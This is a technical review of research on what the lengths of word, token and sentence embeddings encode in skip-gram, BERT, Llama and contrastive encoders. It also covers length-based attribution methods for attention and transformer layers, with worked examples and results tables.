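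Zhou and Bollegala base their explanation on an older model of text as a random walk, in which the squared length of a word's vector grows in proportion to the logarithm of the word's probability. That model treats all words as equally likely in advance. According to *Zipfian Whitening*, skip-gram with negative sampling does not, because it draws its random words by frequency, so informative words should get the long vectors. The random-walk model may explain the GloVe result, but it is doubtful for skip-gram.

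Short training on little text is a plausible alternative explanation. About 80% of the ambiguous words in SemCor occur 32 times or fewer, and each sense accounts for only part of those occurrences. In the physics abstracts, length was still rising with frequency in that range. If this is right, the sense vectors and the information gain results are compatible because they come from different parts of the same length-frequency curve.

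The pattern did not hold for BERT. Zhou and Bollegala averaged BERT's vectors for each word across the SemCor corpus and found a correlation of −0.316 between squared length and log frequency, so more frequent words tended to have somewhat shorter average vectors. For LMMS, a set of sense vectors that other researchers had built from BERT, the correlation was −0.005.

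## Embedding length and information content in BERT, Llama and sentence encoders

The link between length and information in skip-gram vectors depends on how skip-gram is trained. Amigó and colleagues looked for a more general argument. They asked when, for any model and any length of text, a vector's squared length is proportional to the information content, −log *p*, of the text it represents.

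### Why the square of the length

They prove that two conditions are sufficient. One is monotonicity: information content is a smooth, strictly increasing function of length, so two texts with equally long vectors carry equal information. The other is additivity, which means that each entry of the vector makes its own contribution, whatever the other entries are:

*I*(*w*) = *g*₁(*w*₁) + *g*₂(*w*₂) + … + *g*_d(*w*_d), with *g*ᵢ(0) = 0

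The vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) have lengths 3, 4 and 5. If information is additive, the information in (3, 4) is the sum of the information in the other two. Squared length is consistent with this, because 9 + 16 = 25, but length is not, because 3 + 4 is not 5.

To see that only the square works, write information content as a function *F* of the squared length *s*. Its slope in the direction of entry *i* is 2*w*ᵢ*F*′(*s*). By additivity the same slope is *g*ᵢ′(*w*ᵢ), so

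*F*′(*s*) = *g*ᵢ′(*w*ᵢ) / 2*w*ᵢ

The right-hand side depends only on entry *i*. Changing another entry changes *s* but not the right-hand side, so *F*′ must be a constant *c*, and *I*(*w*) = *c*‖*w*‖².

The proof is sound, but monotonicity already assumes most of what a proxy needs, namely that information content depends only on length. The theorem determines only the shape of the curve. Amigó and colleagues justify monotonicity by arguing that an empty text belongs at the origin and that texts with similar contexts lie close together, so distance from the origin should reflect how many contexts a text appears in. This argument makes the condition plausible for some models but does not establish it for any. They say that the conditions are sufficient and need not always hold.

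### Five models on the Brown corpus

For the word-level test, the researchers took the 5,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, calculated each word's information content from its frequency there, and compared it with the squared length of the word's vector in five models. BERT and Llama split many words into several tokens, so the researchers had to combine the token vectors into one vector per word. They tried several methods and list the one that worked best for each model. They also report the average absolute correlation between pairs of vector entries, as a check on additivity.

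| Model | Method for joining word pieces | Correlation between entries | Correlation of information content with squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | none needed | 0.045 | 0.997 |
| GloVe | none needed | 0.053 | 0.989 |
| BERT-base | CLS token | 0.125 | 0.985 |
| ModernBERT-base | largest entry | 0.127 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | joint information | 0.064 | 0.971 |

CLS is a marker that BERT places at the start of every input, and researchers often use its hidden state as a summary of the whole text. "Largest entry" keeps, in each dimension, the value furthest from zero among the pieces. "Joint information" combines two vectors *a* and *b* into a vector that has the direction of *a* + *b* and the squared length ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − *a* · *b*, where the subtracted term discounts their overlap.

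The entries are nearly uncorrelated, which fits additivity but is weak evidence for it, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In some models, the joining method makes a large difference. BERT's correlation drops considerably with any method other than CLS, whereas in ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, CLS does worse than the alternatives. Llama's correlation stays above 0.95 with every method. Someone with a new model would not know in advance which vector to measure, and BERT's best result comes from the CLS vector rather than the vectors of the word's own tokens.

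A correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in length are. BERT normalizes every hidden state, and the average lengths of the example tokens in its sixth layer differed by only a few percent. The differences behind a correlation of 0.985 in BERT could be about as small.

### How averaging raises a correlation

Amigó and colleagues calculated the correlations in the table from averages over groups of words. They sorted the 5,000 words into bands by information content (4 to 5, 5 to 6 and so on), averaged embedding length and information content within each band, and correlated the averages. They report that the correlations across individual words were very low, and attribute this to the Brown corpus, in which some words, such as names, happen to be rare although they are common elsewhere. Averaging was meant to reduce the effect of such words.

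Averaging removes accidents of the corpus, but it also removes every other difference between words in the same band. Suppose there are nine words in three bands:

| Information content | Squared lengths of the three words | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 10, 19 | 10 |
| 6 | 2, 11, 20 | 11 |
| 7 | 3, 12, 21 | 12 |

The three band averages lie exactly on a line, so their correlation is 1, but the correlation across the nine individual words is 0.11. Nearly all of the variation in embedding length is within the bands, so knowing a word's embedding length barely helps predict its band.

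The effect grows with the number of words per band. The Brown corpus has about a million words, so information content runs from about 3 for "the" to about 11 for a word that occurs 20 times (in natural logarithms). Bands of width one would then give around ten points, with an average of 500 words per band. If every band held 500 words and the underlying relation were linear, a correlation of 0.25 across single words would produce a correlation of about 0.985 across the band averages. Information content would then account for 6% of the variation in squared length between words.

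The table supports the claim that rarer words have longer vectors on average in all five models. It doesn't support using length to rank individual words, because the initial correlations were low. The researchers' explanation for the low correlations could well be partly right. Oyama and colleagues trained a skip-gram model on text8 and took word counts from the same text. In that model, information content accounted for about 40% of the variation in squared length across common words (a correlation of 0.63). Repeating the single-word test with counts from a much larger corpus would help show whether the explanation also applies to BERT and Llama.

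### Longer texts

The second half of the study concerns texts of many words. It relies on Claude Shannon's idea of a constant entropy rate, which holds that each additional word adds about the same amount of information. If an embedding's squared length tracks information content, it should then grow in proportion to the number of words *n*.

Amigó and colleagues show that neither of the two usual ways of combining word vectors does this, and they propose dividing the sum by √*n* instead. Their derivation uses an approximation for long texts. With one simplifying assumption, that the words are drawn independently, the expected squared lengths can be written exactly. Let μ be the average word vector and *V* the variance of the word vectors around it, added up over all entries:

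- Sum: *n*²‖μ‖² + *nV*
- Average: ‖μ‖² + *V*/*n*
- Sum divided by √*n*: *n*‖μ‖² + *V*

If ‖μ‖² = 1 and *V* = 99, the expected squared length for a single word is 100 whether the vectors are summed, averaged or summed and scaled. For 100 words, it is 19,900 for the sum, 1.99 for the average and 199 for the scaled sum.

The researchers then measured the lengths on news-like web text, using 100 samples at each token count from 1 to 2,000 (up to 510 for BERT). In every model, as the token count rose, the length of the sum grew at an increasing rate, that of the average shrank, and that of the scaled sum grew linearly.

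This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the link between length and information. The third formula gives a straight line for any collection of vectors whose average is not zero, whatever their lengths encode. For a text that repeats "the" *n* times, the scaled sum has squared length *n*‖*w*‖², which also grows linearly with *n*, although repetitions after the first few add hardly any information.

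The vectors that models compute for a whole text are a better test, because no formula fixes their growth in advance. The squared length of BERT's CLS vector levelled off after 300 to 400 tokens, and the squared length of Llama's last-token vector levelled off near 100. For ModernBERT's CLS vector, it rose steeply at first and then roughly linearly, slowing gradually. Amigó and colleagues suggest that BERT's training caused its plateau, since over 90% of the training sequences had at most 128 tokens. Layer normalization could also explain it, because it limits how long a BERT vector can get, however much text the model reads. The published curves don't show how much any vector grew, because the researchers rescaled each curve to its own minimum and maximum.

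They also tested whether the squared length of individual tokens in longer texts changes as the context grows, and found no consistent pattern across the models. This brief negative result is more relevant to ranking the tokens of a sentence by length than the correlations above 0.97, which concern words on their own and averages over hundreds of them.

Much longer vectors do appear when a model has to read many tokens from a single vector. Zeng and Tan (2026) trained an encoder to compress long texts into a few vectors for a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The encoder learned to produce vectors about 100 times as long as ordinary embeddings, and the language model could not decode them without that length. Length clearly affects decoding here, but the increase doesn't fit the proportional law. Under that law, a vector that replaces 16 tokens, the higher of the two compression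 ratios they tested, should have about 16 times the squared length of an ordinary one, which makes it only four times as long. The extra length may serve a different purpose, such as keeping the layers' updates from changing the vector's direction.

### Average vectors and word frequency

A word's hidden state changes with its context, so a study of word frequency has to combine many vectors for each word. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira did this for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The middle layer of RoBERTa-large also shows the trade-off that "once" and "winked" illustrated between the length of a word's average vector and the variance of its vectors across contexts. Variance there falls almost one-for-one as the squared length of the average vector rises, with a linear slope of −1.008 and an R² of 0.999. In GPT-2, a pre-norm model, the slope gets no steeper than about −0.2 and R² no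 higher than about 0.5.

In BERT's sixth layer, the squared length of a word's average vector falls as the word becomes more common, while the variance rises, so the mean squared length hardly changes with the logarithm of frequency. The shorter average vectors resemble the skip-gram result that words with varied contexts get short vectors. But skip-gram training produces short vectors directly, while in BERT they appear only after averaging over contexts, and no single occurrence of "once", for example, has a short vector.

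Sample size also explains part of the frequency effect. The average of a small sample tends to be longer than the true average because the random parts of the vectors have not fully cancelled. Its expected squared length is too large by the variance divided by the number of occurrences. For "once", which has a variance of 254.2, the squared length of an average over ten occurrences would be about 25 too high, on a true value of about 240. If a word occurs only once, its average vector is that single vector, and its measured variance is zero. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira fitted their lines only to tokens with between 10 and 100,000 occurrences, a range they describe as ad hoc, so the distortion is modest but largest for the rarest tokens.

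They also split the squared length of all vectors in a layer into three parts: the average over the whole text, the differences between words, and the differences between occurrences of the same word. In deeper layers, the average makes up a larger share of the total, and more of the remainder comes from context rather than word identity. Much of a vector's length in deep layers therefore comes from a component that all tokens share, which can't distinguish between them. Oyama and colleagues remove this component by subtracting the average vector before measuring length.

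*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites the skip-gram work and a study of BERT for the claim that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. Its own experiment uses input embeddings, which don't depend on context, and measures how far each one strays from its average position over the later part of training, rather than its length. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of models that predict the next token, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing tokens, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger.

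Bernas and colleagues interpret the distance as random movement around a settled position. But a rare token that is still moving towards its final position would also score high, and rare tokens receive fewer updates, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Either way, the experiment shows that frequency affects the input embeddings of current models, but not that an embedding's length indicates how rare its token is.

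### Informative words in sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, mainly for search and comparing meanings. Most start from a model such as BERT and continue with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. SimCSE, for example, makes a matching pair by encoding the same sentence twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time.

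Older methods that added up word vectors worked better when common words received less weight. Sentence encoders have no such explicit weights, but Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, tested whether contrastive training produces a similar weighting implicitly. For 3,000 sentences from a standard test of sentence similarity, they measured each word's influence on the sentence vector with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients in small steps from an input of only padding to the real sentence. They then related these scores to each word's information gain, calculated from the words that appear in the same sentence.

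| Original model and sentence vector | After contrastive training | R² before | R² after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | SimCSE, unsupervised | 0.000 | 0.324 | 0.002 | 0.173 |
| BERT, average of tokens | SBERT | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.079 | 0.161 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | SimCSE, unsupervised | 0.020 | 0.297 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| RoBERTa, average of tokens | SRoBERTa | 0.042 | 0.314 | 0.055 | 0.240 |
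| MPNet, average of tokens | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.006 | 0.216 | −0.026 | 0.210 |

In four of the five rows, there is almost no relation before contrastive training and a moderate one after it. SBERT is the exception because the average of BERT's token vectors already gave more weight to informative words, and training doubled the slope without improving the fit. In the example sentences, words such as "guitar" and "horse" gained influence, while "is" and the full stop lost some. The trend also held with a second attribution method, with information content instead of information gain, and on other datasets.

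These scores measure influence on the sentence vector, not the length of any token's vector. Kurita and colleagues argue theoretically that the length of a word's embedding reflects its information gain when contrastive training reaches its optimum. But their theory assumes that sentences are compared by dot product, and it leaves out the mixing of context between words. In practice, encoders often use cosine similarity and always mix context.

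*Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* comes closer to showing a direct link. Its word vectors have no layers that could weight the words, so when they are trained to imitate a sentence encoder, the weighting has to be stored in the vectors themselves. The differences in average length between parts of speech grew over the procedure. The resulting lengths depended on a word's part of speech and its effect on sentence meaning, as well as its frequency.

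### Lengths that the training loss ignores

*Optimization Dynamics Imprint Semantic Specificity in Contrastive Embedding Norms* (2026) addresses the finding that the lengths of sentence vectors are not arbitrary, even in encoders that compare texts by cosine similarity, which ignores length. As the title indicates, the proposed explanation is that training makes a vector's length reflect how specific the text's meaning is.

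Training can affect length even when the loss ignores it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write out the gradient of a cosine loss for a vector *q* of length *r* and direction *q̂*:

∇_q *L* = (1/*r*) *P* ∇_q̂ *L*, and so *q̂* · ∇_q *L* = 0

Here *P* removes the part of the gradient that lies along *q*, so each gradient step is perpendicular to *q*. A perpendicular step makes the vector longer. For example, adding the step (0, 1) to the vector (3, 0) gives (3, 1), which increases the length from 3 to about 3.16.

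The factor 1/*r* also means that long vectors turn more slowly. For the vector (6, 0), the same error produces a step of only (0, 0.5). The shorter vector turns by 18 degrees and the longer one by less than 5, so doubling the length cuts the turn to about a quarter. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) prove bounds with this quadratic effect for models that learn without labels.

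If training moved each vector separately, its final length would reflect all the steps it had taken perpendicular to its direction. Inputs with common features take part in more steps, so their vectors should end up longer. Draganov and colleagues find this pattern, with shorter vectors for unexpected inputs, and interpret length as a sign of the network's confidence. In a real encoder, each step changes weights that all inputs share, so a vector's length reflects its own steps less exactly.

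This effect is the reverse of the one in skip-gram, where, among well-trained words, common words with varied contexts have short vectors. A long vector from a cosine-trained encoder may mean that the input is familiar rather than informative. The encoder also produces one vector for the whole text, so individual tokens don't have their own lengths.

Many encoders scale their output embeddings to length 1, so any information in the length is available only before this step. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings (2026)* compares 19 encoders, ten of them trained contrastively, and several of those ten scale their output this way. Amigó and colleagues left out NV-Embed, another encoder, because it also scales its output to length 1.

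If the loss uses the dot product instead, vector length affects the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues show that, when all candidate answers have equally long vectors, training lengthens a search query's vector if its cosine similarity to the correct answer exceeds its average similarity to the candidates, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A longer query vector makes the model more confident without changing the ranking, as a longer hidden state does at the output layer. Changing the length of a candidate's vector can change the ranking.

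In Li and colleagues' experiments with encoders for text and images, using the dot product from the start gave worse results than using the cosine, and the loss repeatedly spiked late in training. In a sample of 5,000 training examples, vectors of similar length also pointed in similar directions, so length partly duplicated the information in direction. They therefore train with the cosine first and use length only in a second stage, which gave better results than the methods they compared it with.

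## Attention weights combined with the length of value vectors

Attention blocks are the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Much early research on BERT judged a token's influence by its attention weight alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) objected in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that each weight multiplies a vector, and that these vectors differ in length. They proposed measuring the length of the product instead.

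### The length of a weighted vector

For one attention head, they write the update to token *i* as

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ), with *f*(*x*) = (*x* *W*_V + *b*_V) *W*_O

Here *x*ⱼ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the attention block. The matrix *W*_V and the bias *b*_V turn it into a value vector, and the matrix *W*_O maps that value vector back to the size of the hidden state. Token *j* therefore adds the vector *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ) to the sum, and the size of its contribution is

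‖*a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)‖ = *a*ᵢⱼ ‖*f*(*x*ⱼ)‖

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and the transformed vector (1, 0), while another has a weight of 0.2 and the transformed vector (0, 10). Their contributions are (0.8, 0) and (0, 2), with lengths 0.8 and 2. The output is their sum, (0.8, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the second token's vector and 0.37 with the first's. The second token largely determines the output even though its attention weight is a quarter of the first's.

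This score is defined for a pair of tokens, unlike the length of an embedding. Within a head, *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the same whichever token is being updated, but the attention weight differs, so a token can contribute a lot to one token and almost nothing to another. To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's weighted vectors from all heads, then take the length of the sum.

### Separators, punctuation and common words in BERT

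The correction matters only if the transformed vectors differ in length. To find out whether they do, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens each, through BERT-base. In an average head, the standard deviation of ‖*f*(*x*)‖ was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT's hidden states all have nearly the same length, so the differences must come mostly from the matrices in *f*.

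Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very high attention weights to commas, full stops, the CLS marker and the SEP marker that ends each passage. Yet changing the weights on SEP hardly affected BERT's predictions, which is odd if the weights measure influence. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens have short transformed vectors, so their contributions are generally small. The Spearman correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for commas and full stops. It was −0.06 for all other tokens, so the two factors offset each other only for the markers and punctuation.

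This supports an earlier guess that a head attends to SEP when it has nothing useful to add. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't simply switch itself off, but it can put most of its weight on a very short vector. *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, gives the general bound:

‖Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ ‖*v*ⱼ‖

If an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on one of length 4, its output has a length of at most 0.49. Adding such a short vector to the hidden state leaves it almost unchanged. In newer models, the first token of the text often has a large attention weight and a short value vector, and is then called an attention sink.

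Rarer words also tended to have longer transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how common they were in BERT's training data, with 1 for the most common, and averaged the vector length ‖*f*(*x*)‖ over all heads. The Spearman correlation between rank and length was 0.75, and it was still 0.69 without special markers, commas and full stops. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 without those tokens.

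The pattern resembles the one in skip-gram vectors, but in BERT it appears after *f* is applied, when the length of a hidden state is related to its word's rarity. Before *f*, the length of a single hidden state is a poor indicator of how informative its word is. The correlation between length and rarity doesn't by itself show that the rarer words affected BERT's predictions more.

### Word alignment in translation

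To compare attention with human judgement, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English word. They scored these guesses against correct pairs marked by people, using the alignment error rate, which is 0% for a perfect match.

When the model has just received the English word "a" and is about to produce "student", attention in the early layers points to "ein", the German for "a", while attention in later layers points to "Schüler", the German for "student". It was therefore not obvious which English word to match the attention to, so the researchers tried both the word just received and the word about to be produced. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

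| Score used to pick the German word | Matched to the next word | Matched to the word just received |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Contribution length, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Attention weight, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Contribution length, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Contribution length, layer with the longest contributions | 83.0 | 25.0 |

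Contribution length beats attention weight in every comparison, by 5 to 8 points. With an error rate of 25.0%, it also beats the word-alignment program fast_align (28.4%), but not the older GIZA++ (21.0%). Much of the gain comes from the marker at the end of the German sentence, which tends to receive large attention weights but has a short transformed vector.

The last row of the table shows that length is an unreliable way to choose the layer. The layer with the longest contributions is the best one for the word just received, but much worse than the average layer for the next word. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason to future work. A plausible explanation is that the longest contributions come from an early layer that deals with the word already received, so they reveal little about the next word.

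### Adding the residual connection and normalization

The residual connection adds the token's existing vector to the attention output, and in BERT a normalization step follows. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the decomposition to cover both steps.

The residual connection is easy to include, since it is already a sum. Normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation, which depends on all the parts together. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part *y*ⱼ of the total *y* can be normalized separately:

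*g*(*y*ⱼ) = γ ⊙ (*y*ⱼ − mean(*y*ⱼ)) / σ(*y*)

The parts then add up exactly to the normalized vector, apart from the bias. Each part is divided by the same σ(*y*), so the division doesn't change their relative lengths. Only the gains γ and the subtraction of the mean can change which part is longest.

The researchers summarized the result with a context-mixing ratio. They divided the length of everything a token receives from other tokens by the sum of that length and the length of what the token keeps from itself. The table gives average ratios for the Wikipedia passages.

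| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the calculation covers the whole attention block, the part of a BERT token's vector that comes from the token itself is typically about four times as long as the part that comes from other tokens. Judged by attention weights alone, nearly everything comes from other tokens. An earlier method assumed an even split between attention and the residual connection. The small contribution from other tokens could explain why other researchers were able to remove or flatten many attention heads with little loss in performance.

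The ratio also depended on the token. In BERT's middle and deep layers, it was 19% to 30% for MASK, the marker that hides a word BERT must predict, compared with 15% to 20% overall. This makes sense because the marker has no meaning of its own to preserve.

Rarer words took less from their context. The Spearman correlation between frequency rank and the mixing ratio was −0.84 with the residual connection included and −0.54 after normalization, compared with 0.16 for attention weights. This fits Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's finding that the vectors of common words vary more from context to context in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that BERT represents a word's importance through this ratio rather than through vector length.

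The suggestion needs qualifying because the correlation disappeared or turned positive in the four smaller versions of BERT, although it was stronger in BERT-large. Also, a low ratio means that a word's own vector changes little, not that other words draw heavily on it.

### Adding the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block processes each token separately, but by then the token's vector already contains parts from other tokens, and the block can strengthen some of them and weaken others. Because of the block's activation function, its output can't simply be split into a part from each token. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0. If two tokens supply 3 and −1, the output is ReLU(2) = 2, but applying ReLU to each part and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3.

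Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, starting from an input of zero. In the example, the slope of ReLU is 1 from 0 to 2, so the parts receive 3 and −1, which correctly add up to 2. The researchers applied this method to every entry of the vector and then took lengths as before. They studied 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa and two small models that predict the next token, GPT-2 and OPT.

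They measured how much each step changed the ranking of contributions between tokens, as 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the contribution scores before and after the step. For the feed-forward network, the change averaged 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalization, which most researchers had left out of their analyses, changed the ranking more, by 0.27 and 0.38.

One of the researchers sorted the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer by hand. The pairs were typically pieces of one word, words that form a fixed expression or a name, or two occurrences of the same word. The strengthening isn't explained by how often two tokens occur together, since its correlation with that frequency was only 0.06 to 0.14 across pairs.

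Later steps undid much of this. In most layers, the vector arriving through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. The feed-forward output also had very large entries in a few fixed dimensions, and the next normalization tended to have small gains in those dimensions. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains, the feed-forward network's score dropped to 0.09 for BERT-base and 0.02 for GPT-2.

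A few large entries can distort any score based on length. An L2 norm squares each entry, so these entries can determine which contribution is longest, even if the next step shrinks them.

### From one layer to the whole model

Scores for a single layer don't show how much an input word matters to the final answer, because after the first layer every vector is a mixture of input words. A method called rollout combines the layers by multiplying their score tables. Suppose that after layer 1, the word "good" makes up 10% of the CLS vector and 80% of the vector at its own position. If layer 2 forms the final CLS vector from 70% of the first vector and 30% of the second, the share of the input word "good" in the result is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

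In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) applied rollout to contribution lengths. Their method includes both normalization steps in a BERT layer but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network. They trained BERT on three classification tasks and compared the method's scores with gradient saliency, which multiplies each input embedding by its gradient and takes the length of the result. The table gives average Spearman correlations for sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

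| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Contribution lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus the second normalization (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding vector length greatly improves the agreement, as does adding the residual connection. Adding the first normalization then destroys the agreement, even though it accounts for more of the layer, and adding the second restores it. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalizations have extreme gains in the same dimensions but in opposite directions, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel. Measuring length between the two normalizations gives a distorted score.

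Computing every variant in the table for 256 sentences took five seconds, while a gradient method that scores all pairs of tokens in every layer took about two hours. But the correlation of 0.77 shows only that GlobEnc's scores are similar to those of one attribution method.

### When long contributions cancel

The length of a term in a sum doesn't reflect its direction, so terms that cancel can still score highly. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 2). The first two cancel, and the output is the third token's contribution, (0, 2). By length, though, the first two tokens each get about 45% of the total and the third gets about 9%.

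The length of a term still measures how far the output would move if that term were removed and everything else stayed the same. Removing the first token's term would change the output to (−10, 2), a shift of exactly 10. Removing both long terms would leave the output unchanged. Whether the long terms count as important therefore depends on whether they are removed singly or together, as it does for two words that give the same clue.

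Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced length with closeness to the output. Their method, ALTI, uses the decomposition of the attention block from 2021. For each part *T*ⱼ of the output *y*, it calculates

*c*ⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*y* − *T*ⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It then scales the scores so that they add up to 1. In the example, ‖*y*‖₁ is 2. The long vectors are both at a distance of 12 from the output and score 0, while the third vector is at a distance of 0 and gets the full score. The L1 norm doesn't square the entries, so extreme ones have less effect on it.

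To test the scores, the researchers deleted up to half of each text's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the drop in the probability of BERT's original answer. A larger drop means that the score is a better measure of token importance. The tasks were classifying sentiment in short sentences (SST-2) and long film reviews (IMDB), and choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

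| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Contribution lengths in the attention block, rollout | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Contribution length does clearly better than attention weights but worse than gradients, and ALTI does better than all three. The second row is a weak version of the length method because it stops after the first normalization, where GlobEnc's correlations dropped sharply. GlobEnc is the fairer comparison, and ALTI still leads it by a large margin. The L1 norm doesn't explain the lead either, since ALTI scores 0.300, 0.286 and 0.374 with the L2 norm.

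ALTI measures each part's closeness to the output, so a part that points in exactly the same direction as the output but is at least twice as long gets a score of 0, although it may be the reason the output points that way. ALTI also doesn't include the classifier after the last hidden state, so it can't show which tokens favoured one answer over another.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) offers another alternative, Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' representations change at the end of the layer. Like contribution length, it estimates how much one token contributes to another, but it does so by running the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block. It did better than the other methods in the paper's tests.

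### Following each token to the prediction

Another way to account for direction is to measure each token's contribution at the model's output. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries these vectors through all the layers and the classifier. This gives each input token a score for each possible answer, so the method doesn't need to measure vector length.

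In the three-token example, suppose the output layer's vector for one answer is (0, 1). The tokens then contribute 0, 0 and 2 to that answer's logit. For an answer with the vector (1, 0), they contribute 10, −10 and 0. The signs show that the long contributions cancel, and comparing the answers shows that a token can be important for one and irrelevant to another. DecompX outperformed both gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in deletion tests.

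Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, did the same for models that predict the next word. They split the final logits *z* into a part *z*ₖ for each context token and a remainder that collects the biases. For the feed-forward blocks, they replace the activation function at each point with its tangent line, which gives the correct value at that point. The parts therefore add up exactly to the model's logits. The importance of token *k* for the next word *w* is the loss in log probability when they subtract its part:

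ΔLP = log₂ *P*(*w*) − log₂ *P*₋ₖ(*w*), where *P*₋ₖ = softmax(*z* − *z*ₖ)

For example, if two candidate words have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If a context token contributed 1.5 to the first logit and nothing to the second, subtracting its contribution leaves logits of 0.5 and 0. The first word's probability falls to 0.62, and ΔLP is 0.5.

Parts can add up exactly to the total without being unique or causal. Tangent lines and integrated gradients both produce parts that add up correctly, but they can divide the total differently. For example, GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, has a tangent slope of 1.08 at an input of 1, but its average slope from 0 to 1 is 0.84. Subtracting a token's part also keeps the attention weights computed with the token present, so the result can differ from deleting the token.

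Oh and Schuler applied the method to the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, on news, broadcasts, conversations and other English texts. ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights, though the correlation was strongest in the first layer. They then took the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and tested which properties were associated with a high ΔLP. After controlling for the distance between the words, the position in the text and the probability of the predicted word, they added one property at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit.

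| Relation between context word and predicted word | Coefficient | Improvement in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Often adjacent in other texts | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| Often in the same document | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Linked by grammar (syntactic dependency) | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Refer to the same thing (coreference) | 0.123 | 26 |

Collocation, the tendency of words such as "medical" and "hospital" to occur together, was the main factor. Grammar came next, and coreference added very little. The improvement from adding each property exaggerates the gap between collocation and grammar, because a property added later gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. The coefficients are on a common scale, and grammar's is not much smaller than collocation's.

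The researchers also used ΔLP to find grammatical partners. The top-ranked context words were correct in 56% of cases, compared with 29% for random words from the same sentence. The figure was 83% for adjectives and their nouns and 80% for compound nouns, which are often collocations. It was 70% for verbs and their direct objects, which are not strong collocations, so grammar seems to have some effect beyond collocation.

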